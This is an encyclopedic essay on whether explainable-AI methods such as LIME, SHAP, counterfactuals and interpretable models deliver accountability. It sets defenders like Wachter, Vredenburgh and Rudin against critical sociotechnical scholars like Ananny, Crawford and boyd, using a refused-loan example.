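# Explainable AI and accountability: the critical and sociotechnical case against relying on transparency

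## What AI explanations offer and what accountability requires

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. Demand for it grew as banks, hospitals, courts and government agencies adopted machine learning, in which a computer derives a decision rule from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote. These rules now help decide who receives a loan, a visa or parole, and the people they affect usually cannot read them. XAI researchers have developed methods that produce a short account of why a system gave a particular output. Policy makers have larger hopes for this work, and supporters of AI ethics guidelines often present transparency as a route to accountability. Transparency is among the most common demands in these guidelines, as Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues observe in *Four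 Facets of AI Transparency* (2023).

Critical scholars in law, political theory and the social study of technology dispute that last step. They mostly grant that explanations are useful, but they argue that knowing how a model reached a result does not give anyone the power to question, correct or punish the organisation that used it. Many of them take a sociotechnical view, which treats the model, the people around it, the organisation and its rules as one system. Judging the dispute requires a fairly exact understanding of what an AI explanation contains and what accountability requires.

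### Three sources of opacity

Outsiders often call a system they cannot inspect a black box, a phrase that covers several different obstacles. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, on which Larsson and colleagues build, distinguishes three. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state deliberately withholds how its system works. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people could not read the code if they had it. The third is the scale and form of machine learning itself. The mathematics does not proceed by steps that correspond to human reasons, so an expert with full access may still be unable to say why the system produced a given output.

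Disclosing how a model works internally can fail to explain it, even when the model is very small. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network with 941 adjustable weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Publishing all the weights would explain almost nothing about its predictions.

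A disclosure law can overcome secrecy, and a competent adviser can make up for a client's lack of skill. XAI methods mainly address the difficulty of understanding a model because of its scale and form. A company can use them and still keep the rest of its system secret, which is one reason companies tolerate them.

### One refused loan, explained four ways

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank whose automated system refuses a loan to a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. In this simplified example, the bank's model has three inputs: age, income and account balance. What the applicant can learn about the decision depends on the kind of model and the explanation method the bank uses.

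The bank might use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read its rule. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes such models as constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or consistent with what experts already know about the domain. Models for data in tables are usually kept short, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. For example, one branch of a decision tree that Günther and colleagues trained on German credit records rejects applicants younger than 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

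Many engineers assume that this simplicity makes models less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth when the data has meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American criminal justice to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules using only age and past crimes predicts equally well. Rudin thinks the real obstacle is the business model, since nobody can charge for each use of three simple rules. Readable models remove the opacity of scale and form, but their readability may also discourage companies from building them.

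If the bank's model is too complex to read, the explanation has to come from a separate procedure that runs after the model produces its output, which is called a post-hoc explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME generates thousands of altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the bank's model on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant. Formally, it finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the bank's model, L measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. The resulting model is called a local surrogate, and it can imitate the bank's model well near the applicant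 but badly a little further away.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also scores each input, and for that reason LIME and SHAP both count as feature attribution methods. Its scores come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. SHAP begins with the average output over all applicants, written E[f(X)], and divides the gap between that average and this applicant's output among her d features:

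f(x) = Φ₁(x) + ... + Φd(x) + E[f(X)]

An invented example shows how the division works. The average applicant has a predicted repayment probability of 0.60, and this applicant has 0.44, below the cut-off of 0.50. Her age makes no difference. If her income is considered first, the model's expected output rises by 0.02 to 0.62, and adding her balance then lowers it by 0.18 to 0.44. If her balance is considered first, it lowers the expected output by 0.10 to 0.50, and adding her income lowers it by a further 0.06 to 0.44. Neither order is the right one, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. This gives −0.14 for the balance and −0.02 for income, and 0.60 − 0.14 − 0.02 is 0.44, as the equation requires.

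Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of scoring features as a sum has all three of these properties: the scores add up exactly to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it as much or more. That is a strong reason to prefer SHAP to more improvised attributions, but the result concerns how to divide an output fairly among features. The −0.14 compares the applicant with an average, so a normal balance would not necessarily raise her score by 0.14.

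A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, rather than dividing credit among the inputs. Wachter and colleagues find one by searching for an altered record x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term pulls the model's output towards the desired result y′, and the second keeps x′ close to the real applicant x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The result depends on the distance function d, which determines which changes count as small. With ordinary squared distance, the search on the law school data changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, an impossible grade. When the researchers divided each change by how much that feature normally varies, the grade average fell only to 3.5 and most of the change was in the exam score. A bank that chooses d therefore also influences whether a refused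 applicant's explanation mentions her savings or her salary.

The table shows the four explanations side by side. Its counterfactual is based on the one Günther and colleagues wrote for the applicant, and the other wordings are illustrative.

| Explanation | What the bank needs | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | A model simple enough to show as it stands | "We refuse applicants with a balance below $14,000 and an income below $60,000." |
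| LIME | The ability to run the model on altered records, a measure of similarity, a limit on the length of the list | "Low balance: strongly against. Income: weakly against." |
| SHAP | The ability to run the model, and data on other applicants to compute the average | "Average score 0.60. Balance −0.14, income −0.02, age 0. Your score 0.44." |
| Counterfactual | The ability to run the model on altered records, a distance function, a desired result | "Your balance is too low. To receive the loan, increase it to $14,000." |

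Only the first row contains the bank's rule. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts and leaves the internal logic alone, and they count this as an advantage, because a layperson can act on it and the bank keeps its trade secrets. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, points to the price: the applicant receives an instruction without the reasons behind it or any sign of how reliable the procedure is. (Even the instruction may fail her, if she is two years older by the time she has saved the money.)

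### Accountability as a relation

People use the word "accountability" loosely and with approval. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and pass a judgement that can bring consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Bovens had European Union officials in mind, but *Accountability Capture* (2025), which also uses his model, notes that researchers on algorithmic systems have since adopted it.

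In the loan case, the actor is the bank, which is the system's deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The software company that developed the model, its provider, may be a second actor with its own account to give. The forum could be a financial regulator, a court or an ombudsman.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include possible consequences. Some would call a relationship accountable once the actor reports, justifies itself and debates. Bovens also requires possible consequences because, in his view, they separate being held to account from merely providing information. The difference matters for XAI because a bank that explains its refusals and discusses them with applicants already meets the looser definition, but it meets Bovens's only if someone can impose consequences for a bad answer. He defines consequences broadly,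 including damaging publicity and pressure applied through another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to act.

The definition also explains why he does not treat transparency as a synonym for accountability. Open government gives forums the information they need, and he calls it a very important prerequisite. But information can be public without any particular body examining it. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a proposal for assigning technical responsibility in recommender systems, makes the same point about explanations. An accountability relationship needs an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority, and an explanation alone provides none of these.

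### From disclosure to consequence

Bovens describes the relationship mostly from the side of officials who must report. For someone subject to a decision, it looks like a series of steps, each of which can fail. The bank discloses something about the refusal. The applicant, or someone acting for her, understands it well enough to see what might be wrong. She challenges the decision before a body that has to hear her. The bank responds to the substance of her challenge rather than sending a form letter. Finally, there is a consequence, such as a reversal, compensation, a fine or a change to the system.

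An XAI explanation discloses information, which its designers intend to help people understand a decision, though they often hope it will do more. Wachter and colleagues write that explanations should help affected people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. Having grounds does help someone challenge a decision. If an applicant reads that her balance is too low and knows that the bank has recorded it wrongly, she has a case she could not have made before. But she can pursue it only if the law or the bank's own procedures give her a way to do so.

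The purpose of helping people do better next time, which XAI researchers call recourse, fits less easily into the chain. Recourse is an affected person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by changing something about her situation. If the applicant saves another $10,000 and gets her loan, she benefits, but the bank has not had to answer to anyone.

XAI methods also don't explain the conduct that Bovens's forum asks an actor to account for. LIME and SHAP explain a model's output, but not the choices people made in adopting and using the model. An applicant who knows that her balance lowered her score by 0.14 does not yet know why the bank bought this model, who set the cut-off at 0.50, or whether anyone checked the results before the bank began refusing people.

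The chain also doesn't have to begin with an explanation of a model. A regulator could start from figures showing that a bank refuses one group of applicants far more often than another, without knowing why any particular application was refused. Wachter and colleagues, who favour individual explanations, expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines the later links in the chain through 43 real disputes in which people made explicit demands of organisations that build, use or govern AI. The paper treats the challengers as forums in Bovens's sense. This stretches his model somewhat, since a lone applicant can question and judge a bank but can seldom impose a consequence on it. The organisations responded with recurring tactics: they denied responsibility, played down the harm,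 restricted the means of complaint, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made a limited concession and delayed the rest. The chain can break even after a penalty is imposed. European authorities fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, but the company, which has no establishment or assets in the EU, did not comply.

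The researchers selected these well-documented and mostly high-profile cases for depth and variety, so the cases cannot show how often challenges fail in general. They probably make the chain look more effective than it is, because a refused applicant who reads her explanation and gives up does not appear in a database of incidents.

### Who needs to know what

The applicant is only one of the people along the chain who might want an explanation. These people need such different things that a method that satisfies one group can be nearly useless to another. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what they know and what they are trying to do.

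Regulators need to reconstruct how an AI system made a decision. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud detection system that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day on 87 features and has a fifth of a second to score and explain each one. Compliance officers and regulators want tamper-evident logs so that they can establish months later how the system came to block a particular payment. The analysts who review flagged transactions want to see which features caused a flag so that they can quickly overrule false ones. A list of features does little to help a regulator who suspects that the model changed between March and June. The Financial Stability Institute's *Managing explanations* (2025) treats explainability as essential to regulatory compliance and consumer trust as well as to accountability.

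Auditors, whom Dhar and colleagues group with compliance officers and advocacy organisations, assess whether a system is fair and robust, so they need to see patterns across many decisions. They could learn almost nothing from the applicant's counterfactual about whether the bank refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

Operators, such as the loan officer who sees the model's score, usually know their field well but know very little about machine learning. They need to judge when to disregard the output. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the patient. But the operator is not the party that must answer for the decision. *The Bidirectional Relationship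 Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) reports a classification that separates users from deployers. In the loan example, the officer is the user, and the bank is the deployer that must account for the decision.

Some of the clearest benefits have gone to developers, who need explanations to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found a problem that the test score had not revealed. The program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

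Dhar and colleagues compare six families of explanation methods and recommend only counterfactuals for affected people, who typically know little about banking or machine learning. They base this recommendation on their judgement, not on an experiment, but it agrees with Wachter's reasons for proposing counterfactuals. They list three possible goals for affected people: to understand a decision, to contest it, or to build trust in it. These goals can conflict, because an explanation that leads an applicant to trust the bank may also discourage her from contesting its decision.

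## The case for giving affected people explanations

Defenders of explanations think the right kind is useful to the people a decision affects. Wachter and colleagues ask what information would help someone act on a decision, and conclude that she can do a lot without knowing how the model works. Philosophers have since argued that people need explanations to defend their interests and to plan their lives. Rudin goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions should not use models that need a separate explanation.

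### Explanations for acting

Wachter and colleagues' standard example is a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused her because she earns £30,000, and that she would have received the loan at £45,000. They defend calling this an explanation with an idea from the theory of knowledge. If a person would stop believing p once q turned out to be false, then q explains her belief, even if q is a bad reason for it. For example, if someone trusts a stranger only because he is a Capricorn, his star sign explains the trust but doesn't justify it. Similarly, the applicant's income can explain the refusal even if income predicts repayment poorly.

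This modest kind of explanation, the counterfactual, is useful for contesting a decision. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about one person. She may have a right to correct errors, but if nobody tells her which items mattered, she has to check them all. If a counterfactual mentions income, she knows to check her income record, and if the figure is wrong she can show that without knowing why the model uses it. Counterfactuals can also reveal a suspect factor, which the person can then take to a lawyer. Race was one of the three inputs in the law school model, and according to some students' counterfactuals, they would have had an average predicted score if their exam result had been higher and they had been white.

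A counterfactual can also help applicants who were refused without any error, by showing whether an expected pay rise makes it worth applying again. The bank may have changed its model by then, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise by contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a set period. This would give the applicant a claim against the bank, which an explanation alone does not.

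"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" gives several reasons besides trade secrets for not disclosing a model's internal logic. Neural networks of the time already had more than ten million parameters, and it was doubtful that anyone could explain the logic of such a model to a layperson. A legal duty to do so might therefore rule out many standard methods. Full disclosure could also expose the personal data of people in the training set. A counterfactual avoids most of these problems.

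In return, they ask for explanations far more often than European law required. People could request them for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part. Companies would offer several counterfactuals for each decision, and would either compute them at once or keep a copy of the model to compute them later. They call this compromise a minimal form of explanation that may not be enough where people need to understand how a system works. It also offers little help to an applicant who thinks income should not count at all.

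### Self-advocacy in institutions people cannot avoid

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) makes a moral argument for giving people more than this. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced to evaluate teachers and used in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers found nobody who could explain the dismissals to them. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

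Vredenburgh argues that Josef K. and the teachers lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, adapting one's conduct to them, and holding decision-makers to account afterwards for mistakes and unfairness. This ability matters most in hierarchies that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that control important goods such as credit. Superiors in these institutions have power over others, and knowledge of the rules is scattered among many employees. She argues that such power is legitimate only if the people under it can follow the rules and get mistakes corrected.

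Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. She sets three conditions for a right, so an important interest is not enough by itself. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and its burdens must be tolerable for everyone.

Under the second condition, evidence of wrongdoing is not enough. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The family was able to act on this limited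 evidence, but Vredenburgh thinks that most applicants without a lawyer for a father would have done nothing. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether the score shows this. She needs to know the reason behind the rule to challenge the employer.

Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions to state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. She also wants them to explain what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan, so that people can plan. She distinguishes this from the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, which describe how a model's output depends on its inputs.

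The condition about cost is harder to meet. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be useless to anyone but an expert, and tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and giving people free expert help in using it, much as caseworkers help people through a welfare system. She cites an Australian programme that issued debt notices to welfare recipients after spreading their annual income evenly over the year. This produced false debts for people with seasonal work, who had earned little or nothing when they claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without an individual explanation.

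That rule was simple arithmetic, though, and a description of a large neural network would be much less accurate. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may be too complex for her solution. She would prohibit such a system if people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules and it either imposes serious harms or decides entitlements. If it distributes benefits, she would tolerate rougher explanations. She also acknowledges that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal of benefits if there is no appeals process. But an appeals process does little for people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

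### Recourse and the ability to plan

Self-advocacy is partly about confronting an institution. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano defend recourse on different grounds in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. They call it a "modally robust" good, meaning that it reliably provides benefits across many possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. A friend who would help in an illness is valuable even to someone who stays healthy. Recourse is likewise valuable to people who are never refused, because they know that a refusal need not be final.

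Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse supports two essential parts of a good life: trust and "temporally extended agency", the ability to make and carry out plans over time. As Pamuk recounts the argument, an opaque bureaucracy exposes people to sudden setbacks that they cannot reverse and that affect other parts of their lives. Someone who loses a residence permit, for example, may also lose a job and a home. On this view, recourse matters even if it does not hold the institution accountable.

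Recourse has to be good to have this value. Rudin points out that the best advice for a loan applicant is whatever she would find easiest to do, but the lender does not know whether that is saving money or finding a better-paid job. The applicant may not know either until she tries. *From Explanation to Recommendation* accordingly treats recourse as a matter of recommending rather than explaining, and takes its ethical standards from the capability approach, which judges arrangements by what people are able to do and be. Pamuk worries that people who must follow the state's instructions to get what they need come further under its power.

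### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin sees these difficulties as a reason to stop explaining black boxes. She argues that no separate explanation can match a model in every case, since a perfect match would make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether their own case is in the other 10%. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its own rule is the explanation.

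Rudin compares COMPAS with a short rule list, using data from Broward County, Florida. The full list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin treats the use of sex as optional. A defendant could check the list against their own record in a minute, and their lawyer could object to its use of sex.

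With COMPAS they would struggle to do either. If 1% of the answers on its questionnaire of more than 130 items are wrong, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. The documentation suggests that people could read the COMPAS model, unlike a neural network, if its owner published it, so the obstacle is probably secrecy.

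A program called CORELS produced the rule list from the data. From a family of possible rule lists it chooses the f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ set at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

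Rudin's argument that interpretable models need not be less accurate also draws on a project to predict electrical failures in New York City. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by interpreting their results and correcting the problems they found in the data, and their most accurate models were simple. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several later studies that also found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability.

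Rudin's claim is narrower than the title of her article suggests. It concerns data with meaningful features, such as age or income. She accepts that deep learning brings major gains in image recognition, although she thinks some interpretability is possible there too. She says she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but allows that one could exist. She also concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and effort to build. Her evidence is strong for loan and parole scores and much weaker for software that analyzes scans or free text.

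Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would forbid companies from deploying a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require them to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Both place the burden on the company instead of the applicant, and the stricter rule would give a regulator a standard to enforce.

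### Whether interpretability is the wrong target

The philosopher Krishnan (2020) doubts that people need interpretability for the purposes they usually give. Buijsman summarises her replies to three of these purposes. The first purpose is to justify believing a system's output, but Krishnan thinks sufficient reliability does that. The second is to detect discrimination, but people can do that by comparing outcomes across groups, and developers can correct for bias without understanding the model. The third is to reconcile a human judgement with a conflicting output, for which it is enough to know which features the system considered.

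She is most persuasive on discrimination, where Wachter and colleagues largely agree that statistics work better. But an applicant cannot learn from group figures whether the bank made a mistake in her own case. American employment law, which Vredenburgh uses as a model, combines the two kinds of information. If hiring statistics show a troubling pattern, the employer must justify its practice.

Buijsman answers Krishnan on her own terms by asking whether reliable systems lead to good decisions. People usually decide what to do with a system's output, and they often rely on it too little or too much. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with software that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their first answer when the software disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters evaluated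 job candidates. Those given software that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those given software that was 75% accurate.

These results show that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactuals have made little or no difference in most experiments, and infers that current methods fail to make the systems understandable. His argument therefore mainly supports explanations that developers of complex models cannot yet provide. He accepts this and proposes that institutions avoid AI systems that largely replace the human decision. They could still use opaque systems in supporting roles, as long as the official can explain the decision without referring to the system's output.

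His point about contesting decisions is harder for Krishnan to answer. An applicant may accept every fact in her file and still think the bank drew the wrong conclusion. A reliability figure gives her no reasoning to dispute.

### Human decisions are opaque too

Another objection is that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Buijsman attributes a medical version of this objection to London (2019). Doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they work. If hospitals choose a less accurate diagnostic system because they can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. London concludes that accuracy should come first where medicine lacks knowledge of the underlying causes.

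Vredenburgh can accept that people are opaque, because the right to explanation she defends applies to any powerful institution that people cannot avoid, however it reaches its decisions. Her example of Josef K., from Kafka's *The Trial*, involves a court that uses no computers. Some human decision-makers already have similar duties. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and British guidance tells employers to record their reasons for disciplinary action. She would make the requirements for algorithms at least as strict, partly because software can produce explanations with little effort. But this saves less work than it seems to, because software may extract an approximate rule from a model, but the institution still has to supply the reasons for using that rule.

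Buijsman adds that human explanations, though imperfect, are useful because other people can judge them. An official's stated reason may not be her real one, but an appeal body can still examine whether it supports the decision.

More recent critics dispute the right itself. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, although legality, fairness or trust may require an explanation in particular cases. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checking, and they argue that these demands conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. The conflict arises for both human and AI decision-makers. The objection seems stronger for choosing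 a chief executive than for lending, where the bank can state in advance that it wants to predict repayment.

### Seven criticisms from medicine

Medicine is a hard test for defenders of explanations because accuracy can save lives there. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer seven criticisms of XAI and find none of them decisive.

| Criticism | Reply by Cinà and colleagues |
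|---|---|
| XAI methods can be wrong or easy to fool | Every technology can fail. Users should know how, and developers should prefer simple models where possible. |
| Users interpret explanations with bias | Train users and design better interfaces. Researchers misuse p-values too, which is no reason to abandon significance tests. |
| No objective measure of a good explanation exists | Run more experiments with users and draw on the social sciences. |
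| Explanations help in general but not for individual patients | This applies mostly to images. A clinician can judge whether a glucose value makes sense as a reason. |
| Clinical trials are the proper test of a medical tool | Do both. Explanations can expose implausible models before an expensive trial. |
| Medicine cannot give up accuracy for explainability | Decide case by case. Simple models are sometimes just as accurate. |
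| Explanations do not suit all users | Offer different methods to different users, with training. |

The replies on individual patients and clinical trials are the most convincing, because they show where each criticism does and does not apply. Cinà and colleagues also answer the comparison with drugs that work for unknown reasons. They note that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because some devices fail in ways the user has to control. AI can also fail in such ways, for example by treating some groups of patients worse or by becoming unreliable when the incoming data change. Several other replies only express the hope that training and further research will solve the problem.

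They find no decisive reason to give up the search for better XAI techniques, but they think the field may be too immature for guidelines to strictly require them. For now, they would allow developers to use XAI and ask them to justify their choice of method. They mainly consider clinicians, developers and regulators as users, so their defence applies more to professional oversight of AI than to a patient's ability to challenge a decision.

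## The critical case that seeing a system does not hold it to account

Some critics of XAI would still object if better methods and more training made every explanation correct and understood by everyone. Their argument is partly political, because a person can know exactly how a system works and have no means of changing it. It is also about knowledge, because someone has to decide what needs explaining, in what terms and to whom, and the critics argue that the people with the least power over AI systems rarely make those decisions.

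### From seeing to controlling

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, describe the usual reasoning behind demands for transparency, which is that observing a system gives people insight, and this insight becomes knowledge that lets them govern the system and hold it to account. The idea is older than computing. A Swedish law of 1766 gave publishers access to government records, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought people behave better the more strictly others watch them. In the twentieth century the same reasoning led to the American Freedom of Information Act, nutrition labels and published hospital death rates.

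But the powerful have also used visibility against the weak. In eighteenth-century New York, the "Lantern Laws" required Black, mixed-race and Indigenous slaves to carry lamps after dark unless a white person was with them. Being seen made them easier to control and gave them no rights. Whether visibility limits power depends on who is watching whom and what the watchers can do about what they see.

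Ananny and Crawford accept that people may need access to a system's code to hold it to account, but they argue that looking inside is sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient. They list ten limits of transparency and, for each, suggest what anyone designing a form of accountability should ask. The table paraphrases the limits and the suggestions.

| Limit of transparency | What to ask |
|---|---|
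| It may have no connection to power | What imbalance of power lets an organisation ignore exposure? |
| It can do harm | Who risks suffering or causing harm if information comes out? |
| It can hide things by revealing too much | Where does people's attention go when they have too much information? |
| It suggests a choice between total secrecy and total openness | Which kind and degree of visibility would produce the result people want? |
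| It leaves the checking to individuals | Do people have the motivation, skills and associations to oversee the system together? |
| It does not necessarily build trust | Who trusts or suspects whom, and how much of this depends on openness? |
| Professionals guard their expertise | Whose authority and specialist knowledge does the system rely on? |
| It favours seeing over understanding | Who can experiment with changing the system, and who can only watch? |
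| Some systems defeat even experts with full access | Do people understand the system well enough to use it, or to build it at all? |
| Systems change over time | Who is responsible for the system at each stage? |

Public shaming works only on organisations that exposure can hurt. Data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, have so far resisted calls for transparency, partly because it is often impossible to trace a piece of information to its source once it has entered their market. An organisation can also obey a disclosure order but defeat its purpose by printing out every record it has and leaving investigators to search hundreds of reams of paper by hand.

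Disclosure can also endanger people who rely on secrecy, as the organisers of the Underground Railroad did when they helped people escape slavery in the United States. Companies make a similar argument when they say that publishing their methods would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The critics therefore need a way to distinguish a persecuted group's secrecy from a company's. Asking who disclosure would harm is a reasonable start, though a bank, for example, can claim that its secrecy protects honest customers from dishonest ones.

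Transparency also burdens the people it is supposed to help. An applicant refused a loan has to find the information, interpret it and compare it with what other lenders disclose, which may be very different. Ananny and Crawford call this a neoliberal model of agency because governments that prefer not to interfere leave oversight to individuals.

The technical limits of transparency are more familiar. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, and engineers with complete access to the system could not say exactly where the problem lay. A program may compute a variable that corresponds to race and keep it in memory only briefly, so a public records request could never obtain it. A system that keeps learning will also have changed by the time anyone has studied its code and training data. Better tools might reduce some of these problems.

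Ananny and Crawford take the sociotechnical view and propose looking across a system instead of inside it. In the loan example, someone looking across the system would ask how loan officers treat a low score, who supplies the data and what happens to complaints. These are good questions, but the article does not say which body should ask them or what would count as a bad answer.

### Openness without a standard or an audience

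In *Transparency ≠ Accountability* (Data & Society, 2016), danah boyd describes a serious flaw, Heartbleed, that entered the code of OpenSSL in 2011 and that nobody identified until 2014. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on OpenSSL for security, and conditions for openness were almost ideal. Anyone could read the code, thousands of expert programmers worked with it regularly, businesses badly wanted it to be safe, and everybody agreed on what it should do.

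Heartbleed shows that public code can contain a serious error for years, but not that secret code would have been safer. The case tells us more about accountability through boyd's point that people agree on what OpenSSL should do, because they have no such agreement about lending or policing. People disagree about whether fairness means giving everyone the same opportunity or correcting existing inequality, and publishing a model cannot settle that disagreement.

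Her better example is scheduling software, which retailers use to spread their employees' hours as efficiently as possible. Workers end up with irregular hours or two shifts without sleep in between, and their children suffer too. The software does what its programmers were told to make it do. An accurate explanation of why one worker got a particular shift would not fix the problem, because the harm comes from the goal the retailer chose and from the fact that only the retailer can change it.

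boyd wants societies to decide which values to aim for before they ask to see the code. She praises computer scientists who adjusted the training data of hiring algorithms so that race and gender could no longer be inferred from other information. They could do this because American employment law gave them a fairly clear definition of equal opportunity. But they also had the training data, so even her best example depended on access. She also says that people would learn nothing from Facebook's News Feed algorithm without its users' data, and that handing over the data would violate those users' privacy. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against letting a regulator inspect the data in confidence.

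Even with a clear standard and full publication, someone still has to examine the system. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience, meaning people who are informed, independent and willing to question a model. They draw on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and the analytics industry.

One of these was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people were less inclined to dispute the results because the model was open. If they were right, openness made people more willing to trust the model even though few had checked its documentation. But this is only the developers' impression, and there was no comparable closed model to compare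 it with.

Expert reviewers can have the opposite problem of being too close to a model. The United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government pensions model. The office was well qualified because it used the same type of simulation, but this also made it unlikely to question whether that type was the right one. Pensim2's developers did not fully understand the model either. One of them regularly worked with its parameters but had no idea how earlier staff had arrived at them.

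Kemper and Kolkman add that examining a model takes far longer than running it, and that developers may have replaced the model by the time a reviewer finishes. An agency that publishes a model would therefore also have to find competent reviewers, including some who do not share its methods, and keep them interested as the model changes. That would make public information more useful, but a critical audience still falls short of a forum in Bovens's sense, because people who discover that a model is wrong may have no power to demand an answer from the agency.

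### Who does the work and who takes the blame

Studying a technical system takes time, and the people it affects often have the most to learn. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) describe this using the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of interpretive labour, the effort to understand others, which he thought generally falls on the less powerful side. Someone who needs health care, for example, has to learn a bureaucracy's rules to fill in its forms, while the bureaucrats can remain ignorant of her life. Kou and colleagues find the same pattern around machine learning, where affected communities, journalists and regulators have to become technically literate to protect themselves, while most researchers seldom consider their experience.

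An XAI explanation can reduce this labour without sharing it more equally. A refused applicant has to work out what "balance −0.14" means and what she could do about it, while nobody at the bank has to find out why a seasonal worker might have a low balance in March.

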